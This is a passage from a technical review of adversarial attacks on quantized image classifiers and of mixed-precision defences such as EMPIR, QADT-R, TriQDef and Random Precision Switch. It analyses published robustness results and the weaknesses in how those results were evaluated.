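Transfer between the other precisions was weaker than a direct attack but still substantial. SPSA perturbations made at full precision cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 23%. An ensemble of these two networks would therefore be vulnerable to an attacker who had never seen the 4-bit one.

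The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, κ, that helps its perturbations transfer. The attack continues until the wrong class's logit leads by κ on the source network, so the perturbation can lose some of that lead on another network and still work. Bernhard and colleagues tried values from 5 to 25 and reported the best. On photographs of house numbers, perturbations made at full precision left the 2- to 4-bit networks with 23% to 27% accuracy, compared with 53% to 55% under the basic iterative method. However, the two attacks had different limits on perturbation size. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations had a smaller ℓ2 norm, about 0.91 against 1.16, but their largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.11, against 0.03 for the basic iterative method.

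### Why many perturbations failed

Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations. Rounding can cancel a perturbation, although it can also enlarge one, and the networks' gradients point in different directions. They measured the average cosine between the input gradients of each pair of networks and found values close to zero. The values were lowest for pairs that included the fully binarized network, which also had the worst transfer.

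Their own results limit how much the rounding of activations can explain. If it were the main obstacle, networks that quantize only their weights should be easier targets. Under the basic iterative method from a full-precision source, they had these accuracies:

| Target | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations quantized | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| Only weights quantized | 28% | 33% | 29% | 27% |

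Rounding the activations made a large difference at 1 bit, a smaller one at 3 bits, and practically none at 2 or 4 bits.

Separate training probably also reduced transfer throughout. Separately trained networks differ even at the same precision, and Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations from an independently trained copy of their network did less damage than perturbations computed on the network itself. Bernhard and colleagues trained only one full-precision network per dataset, so they had no second one for comparison. Their figures therefore combine the effects of changing precision and retraining, and two full-precision networks might provide some of the same protection.

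### A filter that answers only when the networks agree

Bernhard and colleagues noticed that their networks agreed more often on ordinary images than on adversarial ones. They used this to build a defence from five networks, the full-precision network and the fully quantized networks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The system gives an answer only if at least m of the five choose the same class, and otherwise rejects the image. They set m to 4 for CIFAR-10 and to 5 for the house numbers.

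The filter accepted 87% of ordinary images in both datasets, and it classified 90% of the accepted images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 98% on house numbers. The full-precision networks alone accepted every image and classified 89% and 96% correctly. If rejections count as errors, the filter's accuracy was only about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on house numbers.

To measure robustness, Bernhard and colleagues added together the adversarial examples that the filter rejected and those that it classified correctly. For Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network, the total was 60% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on house numbers. They also reported how often the filter answered, which makes it possible to separate the two parts. These are the approximate shares for CIFAR-10, all with a full-precision source:

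| Attack | Rejected | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| SPSA | 32% | 9% | 59% |

Most of the protection came from rejecting images. On house numbers, the filter gave an answer for about 15% of the Carlini-Wagner examples, and almost all of those answers were wrong. Rejecting images may be acceptable in a system that can pass difficult cases to a person. It is less useful if the attacker only wants to stop the system from working, because a perturbation then only has to make the networks disagree.

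On CIFAR-10, two of the three attacks produced more wrong answers than right answers and rejections combined, even though the attacker had looked at only one of the five networks. Bernhard and colleagues chose this threat model with phones and microcontrollers in mind. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the same training data and can query the model for its probabilities, but does not know how the device implements it. This attacker might well download a popular full-precision network, attack it and hope that the perturbation works on the device.

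They acknowledged that this assumption has limits, since an attacker could guess the precision from the device's memory and train a quantized copy. Their conclusion called the defence "useless with an attacker aware of the implementation details" of the model on the device, and they recommended combining it with other defences. They did not test a joint attack on the five networks.

With m = 4, a joint attacker needs only four of the five networks to agree on a wrong class and can ignore the fifth. The fully binarized network is the natural one to ignore, because perturbations from the other precisions transferred poorly to it. On house numbers, where m = 5, the attacker would have to fool the binarized network too.

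### A failed transfer does not rule out a shared perturbation

The premise that perturbations do not carry over between precisions can mean two different things. Let S_A be the set of all perturbations within the budget that fool network A, and let S_B be the same for network B. An attack on A finds one member of S_A, which can be written δ_A. A transfer test and a joint attack then ask different questions:

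$$\text{transfer test: is } \delta_A \in S_B\,? \qquad\qquad \text{joint attack: is } S_A \cap S_B \text{ non-empty?}$$

If a perturbation made against network A also fools network B, the sets of perturbations that fool each network overlap. If it does not fool B, the sets may still overlap, because an attack on A follows only A's gradient and can miss even a large overlap. An ensemble that fails only when both networks are fooled is safe on an image exactly when the two sets do not overlap. If the networks must also agree on the same wrong class for the attack to succeed, as with a vote or a filter, the attacker can use only part of the overlap.

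Bernhard and colleagues' data contain direct evidence of overlap. They took the fast gradient sign examples that fooled one network and counted how many also fooled the other four:

| Source | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 31% | 33% |
| 1 bit | 9% | 9% |
| 2 bits | 37% | 41% |
| 3 bits | 31% | 43% |
| 4 bits | 33% | 39% |

For every source network except the binarized one, about a third or more of the successful perturbations fooled all five networks. Each perturbation came from a single step along one network's gradient, so the attack found these shared perturbations by accident. An attack designed to find them should find more, though these figures don't show how many more.

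Gradients at right angles do not prevent this either. Under the linear calculation given earlier, fooling four such networks takes a perturbation twice as long as fooling one. Bernhard and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the 32-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks directly with perturbations whose ℓ2 length averaged 0.55 to 0.60. Doubling that gives about 1.2, and the usual limit of 0.03 per pixel value allows a length of up to 1.66. The estimate is rough, because it uses averages and ignores how the changes are spread over the pixels, but it suggests that the limit allows a perturbation that fools four of the five networks.

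### Substitute models that use rounding

Attackers can also improve transfer without any access to the target, by choosing a better source. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, tested the belief that perturbations transfer poorly between precisions on two ImageNet architectures, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. They used a momentum-based relative of PGD with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against ResNet-18 at four precisions:

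| Source | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, 2 bits | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | 89.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | 91.9% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 95.3% |

The results for a ResNet-18 source confirm that a gap in precision lowers the success rate when the architecture stays the same. But perturbations made on a 2-bit ResNet-34 succeeded more often than those made on the full-precision version against every target, including the full-precision ResNet-18. A 2-bit ResNet-18 was the better source against ResNet-34 targets at 5 bits and below, while a full-precision ResNet-18 was slightly better against those at 8 and 32 bits.

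The perturbation budget here is four times the usual one for ImageNet, which partly explains why even the worst transfer succeeded 80.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that a 2-bit source is an attacker's best choice on average, because attackers seldom know the target's architecture or precision.

Their quantization aware attack trains one substitute network to work with both rounded and unrounded activations. It starts from an ordinary 2-bit network and fine-tunes it for one pass through the training data. The weights stay at 2 bits, while the activations alternate between 2 bits and full precision with each batch. The attack then alternates the activation precision in the same way at each step, so a perturbation that works with only one kind of activation makes little progress.

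Yang and colleagues left the weights alone because their networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values using the average and spread seen in training. These statistics differ so much between 2-bit and 32-bit weights that one set cannot work for both. Activation rounding comes after this rescaling and does not cause the same problem.

On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255, almost the same as Bernhard and colleagues' 0.03. These are success rates for perturbations made on a ResNet-20 substitute:

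| Target | Ordinary PGD | Quantization aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8 bits | 74.8% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 72.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| AlexNet, 1 bit | 47.0% | 73.9% |
| Average of all 11 quantized targets | 56.0% | 79.0% |

The 2-bit network resisted more than a third of the perturbations made with ordinary PGD, but only about a tenth of those made with the better substitute. The perturbations usually fooled even 1-bit networks with a different architecture, although the binarized network had been the hardest to fool with transferred perturbations in Bernhard and colleagues' tests. The attacker had no access to any of these targets.

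Yang and colleagues also examined the two explanations for poor transfer. To study rounding, they measured how far an adversarial image moved the values in each layer of a quantized ResNet-34, relative to the original values. Perturbations from a full-precision source moved these values much less than direct attacks did, which fits the idea that rounding erases part of a perturbation. Perturbations from the quantization-aware substitute lost less of their effect.

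Gradient direction explains less of the improvement in transfer. The average cosine between a ResNet-34 substitute's gradients and those of 16 target networks rose from 0.118 for the full-precision version to 0.125 for the quantization-aware version, while the average success rate against seven undefended full-precision ImageNet networks rose from 58.2% to 79.1%. Such a small change in the cosine is unlikely to have caused such a large change in success. A designer who measures only the angle between gradients could easily miss the improvement.

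They compared their quantization aware substitute with attacking separate 32-bit and 2-bit networks together, either by averaging the two networks' logits, averaging their probabilities, or picking one network at random for each step. The substitute transferred better to every ImageNet target except ResNet-50, where averaging logits was slightly ahead. This comparison concerns unknown targets. An attacker who has the ensemble's members can attack them directly and does not need a substitute.

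### Patches that work at every precision

A patch attack replaces a small part of the image with a pattern. The attacker may choose any pixel values inside the patch, so the attack is limited by the patch's area instead of the usual ε. The patch is plainly visible. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 6 × 6 pixel patch covers 3.5% of the area.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches on full-precision networks and tested them on quantized versions of the same architectures. With an attack called LAVAN, they got these success rates:

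| Network and dataset | 32 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 99.9% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 98.1% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The CIFAR-10 patches lost little of their effect. The ImageNet patches lost much more, but still succeeded more than half the time at 2 bits. Shifting or rotating the patch made little difference. On a 2-bit ResNet-56, it succeeded 70.1% of the time after an 18-pixel shift in each direction and 70.4% after a 30-degree rotation.

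Guesmi and colleagues think patches survive because they produce strong, localized activations that persist in the network's inner layers after rounding. This makes sense, since rounding is more likely to erase a small change than one that crosses several quantization levels. Patches also had more similar gradients across precisions. The cosine similarity between the gradients at 32 and 8 bits was 0.28 for patches, but for PGD perturbations it fell as low as 0.08 at 2 bits.

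The effect of precision also depends on the type of patch. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) also reports results for the older Adversarial Patch attack, whose success rate falls further. On VGG-16 it dropped from 95.7% at full precision to 48.9% at 2 bits. Lower precision therefore gives some protection against some patches, but a designer cannot count on the attacker choosing those.

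Adversarial training on patches did not stop patch attacks by itself. In an 8-bit network trained this way, 40.6% of 8 × 8 patches like those used in training fooled the network, compared with 71.4% of same-size patches made on a 4-bit network. As with Yang and colleagues' substitutes, making the attack on a low-precision network helped it fool a model prepared for other attacks.

### Training one network at several precisions

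The 2025 paper proposes a defence called QADT-R, which trains a single network to resist patches at any precision. At each training step, it randomly sets the bit width of the weights and activations to 32, 8, 5, 4 or 2. It then makes patches on the quantized network and trains on the patched images. It also adds random noise to the gradients, which is supposed to make patches harder for an attacker to optimise.

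The benefit of that last step is unclear. The noise is added only during training, so an attacker who has the finished network can compute its gradients without it. If the noise helps, it probably does so by changing what the network learns.

On CIFAR-10, Guesmi and colleagues report that LAVAN succeeded against QADT-R 28.5% of the time at 32 bits and 19.3% at 2 bits, compared with 51.4% and 39.7% against ordinary patch training. The gap was wider for patches with shapes, sizes or precisions that the networks had not seen in training. At 2 bits, these patches succeeded 21.0% of the time against QADT-R and 65.3% against patch training. QADT-R also reduced accuracy on unattacked images at 2 bits from 78.2% to 75.1%.

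A year later the same researchers took nearly the opposite approach. QADT-R looks for features that stay the same at every precision, whereas Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, train the precisions to have different features. All precisions share one set of underlying weights, and each has its own rounding settings. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{adv}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{features}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{gradients}}.$$

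The first two terms are the average losses on ordinary and patched images over the precisions in use. The feature term penalises pairs of precisions whose inner layers detect similar edges and textures in a patched image, and the gradient term penalises pairs with similar input gradients. Training begins at high precision and gradually adds lower precisions, because 2-bit networks are unstable if trained from the start.

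The gradient term is based on an observation about undefended networks. Patches transferred well even though the gradients at full precision and at 2 bits were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only 0.05. Guesmi and colleagues looked for another kind of similarity by comparing the gradients as images, using a standard descriptor that records how strongly edges run in each direction in each small area. All pairs of precisions scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on this measure.

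That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the descriptor's entries are never negative and so even unrelated pictures get a high cosine. For example, two long lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. The scores also barely changed between pairs whose ordinary cosines ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Without a comparison with unrelated gradients, it is hard to tell whether the scores reflect a shared weakness.

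The feature term seems to do more of the work. These are LAVAN's success rates on CIFAR-10 with parts of the defence removed:

| Training | 32 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature term | 65.2% | 61.1% | 59.7% | 55.9% |
| Without the gradient term | 43.2% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 37.6% |
| Complete TriQDef | 32.4% | 30.2% | 28.4% | 26.2% |

Some of the published figures may be unreliable because they are reported inconsistently. For ordinary patch training on ImageNet, the TriQDef paper gives 53.4% at 32 bits and 37.1% at 2 bits as attack success rates in one comparison and as robust accuracies in another. It also lists the 2024 paper's ImageNet results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 under post-training quantization, but the 2024 paper says those networks were quantized during training. In the QADT-R paper, 19.3% of attacks succeed against the complete defence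 at 2 bits in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, but 31.3% succeed in the ablation test. Lower precision strengthens the defence in the main comparison but weakens it in the ablation test.

Neither the QADT-R paper nor the TriQDef paper reports results against an attacker who optimises over all the precisions. The main text of the QADT-R paper compares attack success rates one precision at a time. The TriQDef tests include PatchAttack, which adapts its patches by querying the model. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 43.2% of the time at 32 bits and 20.7% at 2 bits. PatchAttack is a harder test than a fixed patch, but it still targets one precision.

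The TriQDef paper does describe a suitable attack. It draws several precisions b₁ to b_K at random, places the patch P at random positions, averages the gradients and updates the patch:

$$P \leftarrow \Pi\Big(P + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_P \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_{b_k}(x^{(k)}_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

Here η is the step size, f_{b_k} is the network run at precision b_k, and Π keeps the pixel values valid. Guesmi and colleagues propose this procedure for generating training patches and for adaptive settings, but they don't report a separate success rate for an attacker who uses it against the finished network. Testing this would take little compute because all the precisions share the same underlying weights. TriQDef's penalties resemble the gradient alignment loss, which looked much stronger against PGD than against an attack that balanced the ensemble members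 better.

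## EMPIR: a vote among models of different precision

Sen and colleagues presented EMPIR, short for "ensembles of mixed precision deep networks for increased robustness", at ICLR in 2020. It takes a vote among networks of different precision. They reasoned that if low-precision networks are hard to fool, and networks of different precision fail on different perturbations, then the vote should be harder to fool than any one of the networks.

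EMPIR was based on a trade-off observed in MNIST networks trained at several precisions. Networks with fewer bits were more accurate under attack by the fast gradient sign method but less accurate on ordinary images. EMPIR was meant to combine the strengths of both, using a full-precision member to keep ordinary accuracy high and low-precision members to resist attacks. However, Galloway and colleagues had found with binarized networks that a network can do well against this single-step attack simply because its gradients are poor.

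### Three networks, one vote each

EMPIR allows any number of members, but the versions Sen and colleagues tested most thoroughly have one full-precision member and two low-precision ones. All three have the same layers and are trained separately from different random starting weights. The ensemble predicts the class that gets the most votes.

| Dataset | First low-precision member | Second low-precision member | Extra storage for weights |
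|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 18.8% |

The last column follows from counting each k-bit weight as k/32 of a full-precision one. For running time, relative to a single full-precision network, Sen and colleagues use

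$$\text{time} = M + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{v_{32}}{v_{k_i}},$$

where M and N are the numbers of full-precision and low-precision members, and v_k is the number of k-bit operations the chip performs per second. They kept both the extra time and the extra storage below 25%. With two low-precision members, this means that each must run at least eight times as fast as the full-precision one if they are equally fast. On a chip where they run only four times as fast, they would add 50%.

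Within those limits, Sen and colleagues picked the combination with the highest average accuracy under four attacks, among those that lost at most two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. They then reported its accuracy under the same four attacks. If weights and activations can each have 2, 3 or 4 bits, there are 45 possible pairs of low-precision members. Choosing the best of so many tends to exaggerate accuracy under attack and favours any pair whose rounding happens to hinder these particular attacks.

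Voting slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The full-precision member alone classifies 74.5% of them correctly, and the two low-precision members classify 64.6% and 61.8% correctly. The ensemble reaches 72.6%, so the two weaker networks sometimes outvote the better one when it is right.

### The reported results

Sen and colleagues attacked the full ensemble with white-box versions of the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini-Wagner. The first three had a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets. The basic iterative method and PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01, except on ImageNet, where PGD took five. Carlini-Wagner ran for 50 iterations.

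| Dataset and model | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | PGD | Average of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single network | 98.87% | 3.69% | 14.32% | 0.90% | 0.77% | 4.92% |
| MNIST, EMPIR | 98.89% | 86.73% | 67.06% | 18.61% | 17.51% | 47.48% |
| CIFAR-10, single network | 74.54% | 13.38% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% | 11.58% |
| CIFAR-10, EMPIR | 72.56% | 48.51% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% | 26.78% |
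| ImageNet, single network | 53.23% | 9.94% | 10.29% | 10.81% | 10.30% | 10.34% |
| ImageNet, EMPIR | 55.09% | 29.36% | 21.65% | 20.67% | 11.76% | 20.86% |

EMPIR's main claim was an average improvement across attacks, shown in the last column, of 42.6 percentage points on MNIST, 15.2 on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on ImageNet. But an attacker would use the attack that works best, so this average is a poor measure of robustness. Under PGD, the improvement was 16.7 points on MNIST, 2.9 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet.

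The Carlini-Wagner attack accounts for more than half of the average improvement on CIFAR-10. It needs many iterations because it also has to find the right balance between keeping the perturbation small and making it succeed. Tramèr and colleagues called even 1,000 iterations rather low in their analysis of the ensemble by Pang and colleagues. Many of the images that still look robust after 50 iterations probably do so because the search was unfinished.

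One experiment on MNIST comes closest to separating the effect of precision from the effect of adding members. Under the fast gradient sign method, a single full-precision network had 14.3% accuracy, an ensemble of three full-precision networks had 31%, and an ensemble of three low-precision networks had 56.9%. This seems to support low precision, but the EMPIR version with one full-precision member did better still, at 67.1%. If the low-precision members supplied the robustness, replacing one of them with a full-precision network should have lowered accuracy. The bit-widths may have differed between the all-low-precision ensemble and the EMPIR version, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that these accuracies depend partly on how well the attack works against each mixture.

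The comparison with adversarial training is also hard to interpret. Sen and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples averaged 11.1% accuracy under the four attacks, slightly below the undefended network. They trained it with a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost ten times the standard one, and listed only defences that lost less than five points of accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues got a far more robust network by training at the standard budget, so Sen and colleagues' training run seems to have failed, which makes it a poor benchmark.

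Sen and colleagues also built a version of EMPIR from members trained on fast gradient sign examples. On MNIST, this raised average accuracy across the four attacks from 47.5% to 51.2%, but accuracy under PGD, the strongest of the four, fell from 17.5% to 5.2%.

### Signs of weakness in the original attacks

A majority vote has no gradient, so at each step of the attack Sen and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning class and ignored the others. This is reasonable at first, because those members' votes make the ensemble's answer correct. MORA, the attack by Yu and colleagues, also ignores members that are already wrong.

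The attack's objective changes whenever a vote changes. Suppose all three members classify an image correctly, and a few steps fool the first one. Its gradient drops out of the average, so the next steps target only the other two and may return the first to the correct class. Its gradient then rejoins the average, and the attack can repeat this cycle without fooling two members at once. This could have inflated the reported accuracy, but how often it happened can't be determined from the rule alone.

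The results for the basic iterative method and PGD give a clearer sign. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks had the same budget, step size and number of steps, and differed only in PGD's random starting point. Yet the basic iterative method left 24.59% accuracy and PGD left 13.55%. For the undefended network the gap was only 1.3 points. The single-step attack left 20.45%, so it also beat the 40-step basic iterative method. Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign.

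The ImageNet results are stranger, because PGD did more damage in five steps than the basic iterative method did in 40 steps from the original image, even though PGD could move each pixel value by at most 0.05 from its random starting point. The random start seems to have helped a great deal. It may have moved the networks away from points where their gradients were useless, or the noise may have made some members misclassify the image before the first step. The gap shows that the basic iterative method missed many adversarial examples within its budget, but it isn't enough to determine why, or how many PGD missed as well.

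The accuracy of the undefended networks is suspicious too. A good attack on an undefended network should leave almost no correct answers, because it pushes every image towards a mistake. Yet on CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 10% and 14% under every attack, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The ImageNet networks also kept about 10%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

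A likely explanation comes from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They found that the original EMPIR attack tried to move each image away from the class the model had predicted, where it should have used the true class. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack pushed it away from the wrong answer and sometimes onto the right one. The following comparison shows how much this could matter:

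| Dataset | Single network: wrong before the attack | Single network: correct after PGD | EMPIR: wrong before the attack | EMPIR: correct after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 0.77% | 1.11% | 17.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.46% | 10.69% | 27.44% | 13.55% |
| ImageNet | 46.77% | 10.30% | 44.91% | 11.76% |

On every dataset, the single networks' remaining accuracy could come entirely from images that they originally misclassified and the attack corrected. The same is true of EMPIR on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where PGD may have fooled the ensemble on every image it originally got right. On MNIST, EMPIR made too few mistakes for corrected images to account for all of its remaining 17.5% accuracy. These totals don't show which images the attack corrected, so this explanation is an inference.

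Zimmermann and colleagues discovered the error while checking a test for weak attacks. Their test keeps a model's inner layers and retrains the final one as a two-class classifier, so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that misses these examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Of the thirteen published evaluations they tried, eleven failed, but EMPIR's passed with a perfect score. The error has no effect in this test because the retrained classifier labels every starting image correctly, which makes the predicted and true classes the same.

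That perfect score suggests that the attack still had useful gradients despite the rounding. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that the attack was sound but used incorrectly, and accuracy fell drastically when they switched to one that used the true class. The choice of loss seems to matter as well as the label, because PGD with EMPIR's own loss and the true labels still leaves 11.6% accuracy at ε = 0.1 on the released CIFAR-10 models.

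### The attack that broke it

Tramèr and colleagues chose EMPIR as one of their thirteen cases because it took a different approach from the other ensembles they had studied. They first suspected that rounding had blocked the gradients, but found that the code already contained a substitute gradient for the rounding step. They therefore expected plain gradient descent on the whole ensemble to be enough, as long as the gradient reached every member.

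They averaged the three members' probabilities and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the result, the mean-probability loss described earlier. They knew this loss was inconsistent with the vote but wanted to try the simplest option before designing a better one, and they were surprised that it worked.

| | Original PGD evaluation | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.031 |
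| Steps | 40 | 100 |
| Members that supply the gradient | Those that voted for the winning class | All three |
| Class the attack moves away from | The predicted one | The true one |
| Remaining accuracy | 13.55% | 1.5% |

The second attack had a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original 0.1. Every perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so EMPIR's robust accuracy at the original budget is also at most 1.5%. The original evaluation overestimated it by at least 12 percentage points.

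Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss and the label and added extra steps, but did not test these changes separately. The result shows that the original attack was weak, but not how much each change contributed to the improvement.

### Why an inconsistent loss was enough

An attack that lowers the average probability of the true class can leave the vote unchanged, as in the example of images A and B. But the average can't fall below about 0.067 while two of the three members still vote for the true class. Each of those two must give that class the highest of its ten probabilities, which is at least 0.1, so the average over the three members is at least 0.2/3.

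Once the attack pushes the average below 0.067, the true class can't have a majority, though it might still win a three-way tie with one vote, depending on how the code breaks ties. Below 0.033, it has no votes. An intermediate loss can mislead an attacker, but a high enough loss guarantees that the attack succeeds.

Whether an attack can get that far depends on the networks and the perturbation budget. EMPIR's members had no adversarial training in this test, and PGD can usually make such networks confident in a wrong answer. The budget was also large, about twice what Athalye and colleagues had needed to break a network roughly as robust as an ordinary one. That allows the larger perturbation needed to fool several members whose gradients point in different directions.

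If the members were harder to fool, the attack would more often stop at intermediate values, where the inconsistency matters. An evaluator who reused this loss on an adversarially trained ensemble could then overestimate its robustness. Even for EMPIR, Tramèr and colleagues leave finding a consistent loss that reduces the last 1.5% to zero as an exercise for the reader.

### How much quantization contributed

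Another test is to attack each member separately and see whether some are harder to fool. On the released CIFAR-10 models, 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 leave the full-precision member with 0.02% accuracy and the two low-precision members with 0.98% and 1.06%. The low-precision members are slightly more accurate, but the attack needs a substitute gradient only for them, and an imperfect substitute could easily cause a difference of one percentage point.

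The ensemble's accuracy of 1.5% is barely higher than that of its strongest member. The vote fails only if a single perturbation makes at least two networks misclassify the image, and at least one of those networks always has low precision. Such perturbations evidently exist for nearly every image, so the differences in precision give almost no protection at this budget.

That still doesn't isolate the effect of quantization. Isolating it would require running the same attack on three full-precision networks with the same layers, also trained from different random weights. If they also kept about 1.5% accuracy, quantization would have contributed nothing. If their accuracy fell to 0%, quantization might have contributed up to 1.5 points, though the same doubt about the substitute gradient would apply. Sen and colleagues made this kind of comparison only on MNIST and with the single-step attack,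 and Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the mixed-precision ensemble.

The budget is also too large to reveal a smaller advantage. If quantization made the shortest successful perturbation 20% longer, an attack with a budget well above that length would still succeed almost every time. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying a smaller budget of 4/255, half the standard limit, but they report no results for it.

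### What a defender could change

Tramèr and colleagues accept that other versions of the techniques behind EMPIR and the rest of the defences they broke might improve robustness, provided that testing with a strong adaptive attack confirms it.

Sen and colleagues used 2 to 4 bits when they varied the ensemble's make-up. Bernhard and colleagues found that fully binarized networks shared the fewest perturbations with networks of other precisions, so 1-bit members might be a better choice. An attacker who needs two votes out of three can ignore one binarized member but not two. Using binarized members would lower accuracy on ordinary images, and a joint attack might still find perturbations that the members share.

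A defender could add several more members with 2-bit weights, since each adds only a sixteenth of the full-precision network's storage. But under the linear calculation given earlier, with gradients at right angles, going from three members to seven makes the required perturbation only 1.4 times as long, because the attacker has to fool four members instead of two. One full-precision member and six 2-bit ones would also need 37.5% extra storage, above the 25% limit.

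EMPIR's members train independently, so their differences come only from their random starting weights and their precision. A defender could instead train them together and penalise similar gradients or features. The gradient alignment loss and related methods already do this at full precision, but the MORA attack reduced all of those ensembles to almost zero accuracy at ε = 0.03. Low-precision members might respond differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

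Adversarial training is the most promising option because it makes the members themselves harder to fool, but its benefit depends on the strength of the attack used for training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack had failed to find adversarial examples reliably. EMPIR's adversarially trained version used the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack. On CIFAR-10 it kept 14.7% accuracy under the original PGD evaluation, barely more than the ordinary version's 13.6%. To show that mixed precision adds any robustness, a defender would have to compare the ensemble with a single network that had the same training, and with full-precision ensembles of the same size.

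### Later tests

Zimmermann and colleagues confirmed in 2022 that EMPIR does not withstand a corrected attack. Yao, Bielik and colleagues use EMPIR in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* to illustrate attacks that experts had designed by hand, but it is not among the 24 defended models for which they report results. A brief literature search up to October 2026 found no later re-test of EMPIR and no joint attack on a similar ensemble with fixed, mixed precisions. It therefore seems that no one has tested 1-bit members, larger votes or joint training in this setting, and the best available figure for a fixed mixed-precision vote on CIFAR-10 is still the 1.5% from 2020.

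## Randomly chosen precision and stochastic quantization

EMPIR runs the same three networks on every image, so an attacker can compute a perturbation against exactly those networks. Other quantized defences randomize part of the computation, so the attacker knows the possible computations but not which one will run. Some choose a precision at random for each image, and others randomly round each number up or down. Choosing one precision also takes less computation than voting, because the system runs only one network per image.

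### A new precision for each image

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence called Random Precision Switch and a chip that runs networks efficiently at many precisions. The defence keeps one set of weights. For each image, it rounds the weights and activations to a randomly chosen precision, by default between 4 and 16 bits.

The idea came from a transfer experiment in which Fu and colleagues quantized an adversarially trained network to several precisions and tested perturbations made at one precision on the others. At low precisions, the network was notably easier to fool when the attack used the same precision, but perturbations did less damage when the precisions differed. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports the same effect in adversarially trained networks that are quantized after training, and uses random precision in both training and inference.

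Random Precision Switch changes adversarial training in two ways. At each training step, it picks a precision at random, computes perturbations at that precision with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and updates the shared weights. It also keeps separate batch normalization statistics for each precision, so that the network stays accurate at all of them. Fu and colleagues also wanted the separate statistics to make the precisions less alike, so that fewer perturbations would transfer between them.

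The table compares an adversarially trained full-precision network with the same architecture under Random Precision Switch, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Full precision | Random Precision Switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.02% | 82.16% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 65.15% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 57.88% | 71.44% |
| Bandits (no gradients) | 59.75% | 71.75% |
| PGD on the average of all precisions, 20 steps | 51.17% | 60.14% |
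| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% |

Except in the averaged attack, the attacker also picked a precision at random from the defender's set. If the set contains every whole number of bits from 4 to 16, an attacker who draws one precision per image matches the defender's choice only one time in 13. Ordinary PGD was then almost always a transfer attack, with adversarial examples made at one precision and tested at another.

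### What a wrong guess is worth

Suppose accuracy is 40% when the attack and the network use the same precision, and 60% when they differ. With five equally likely precisions, the attacker guesses right a fifth of the time, so the expected accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 56\%.$$

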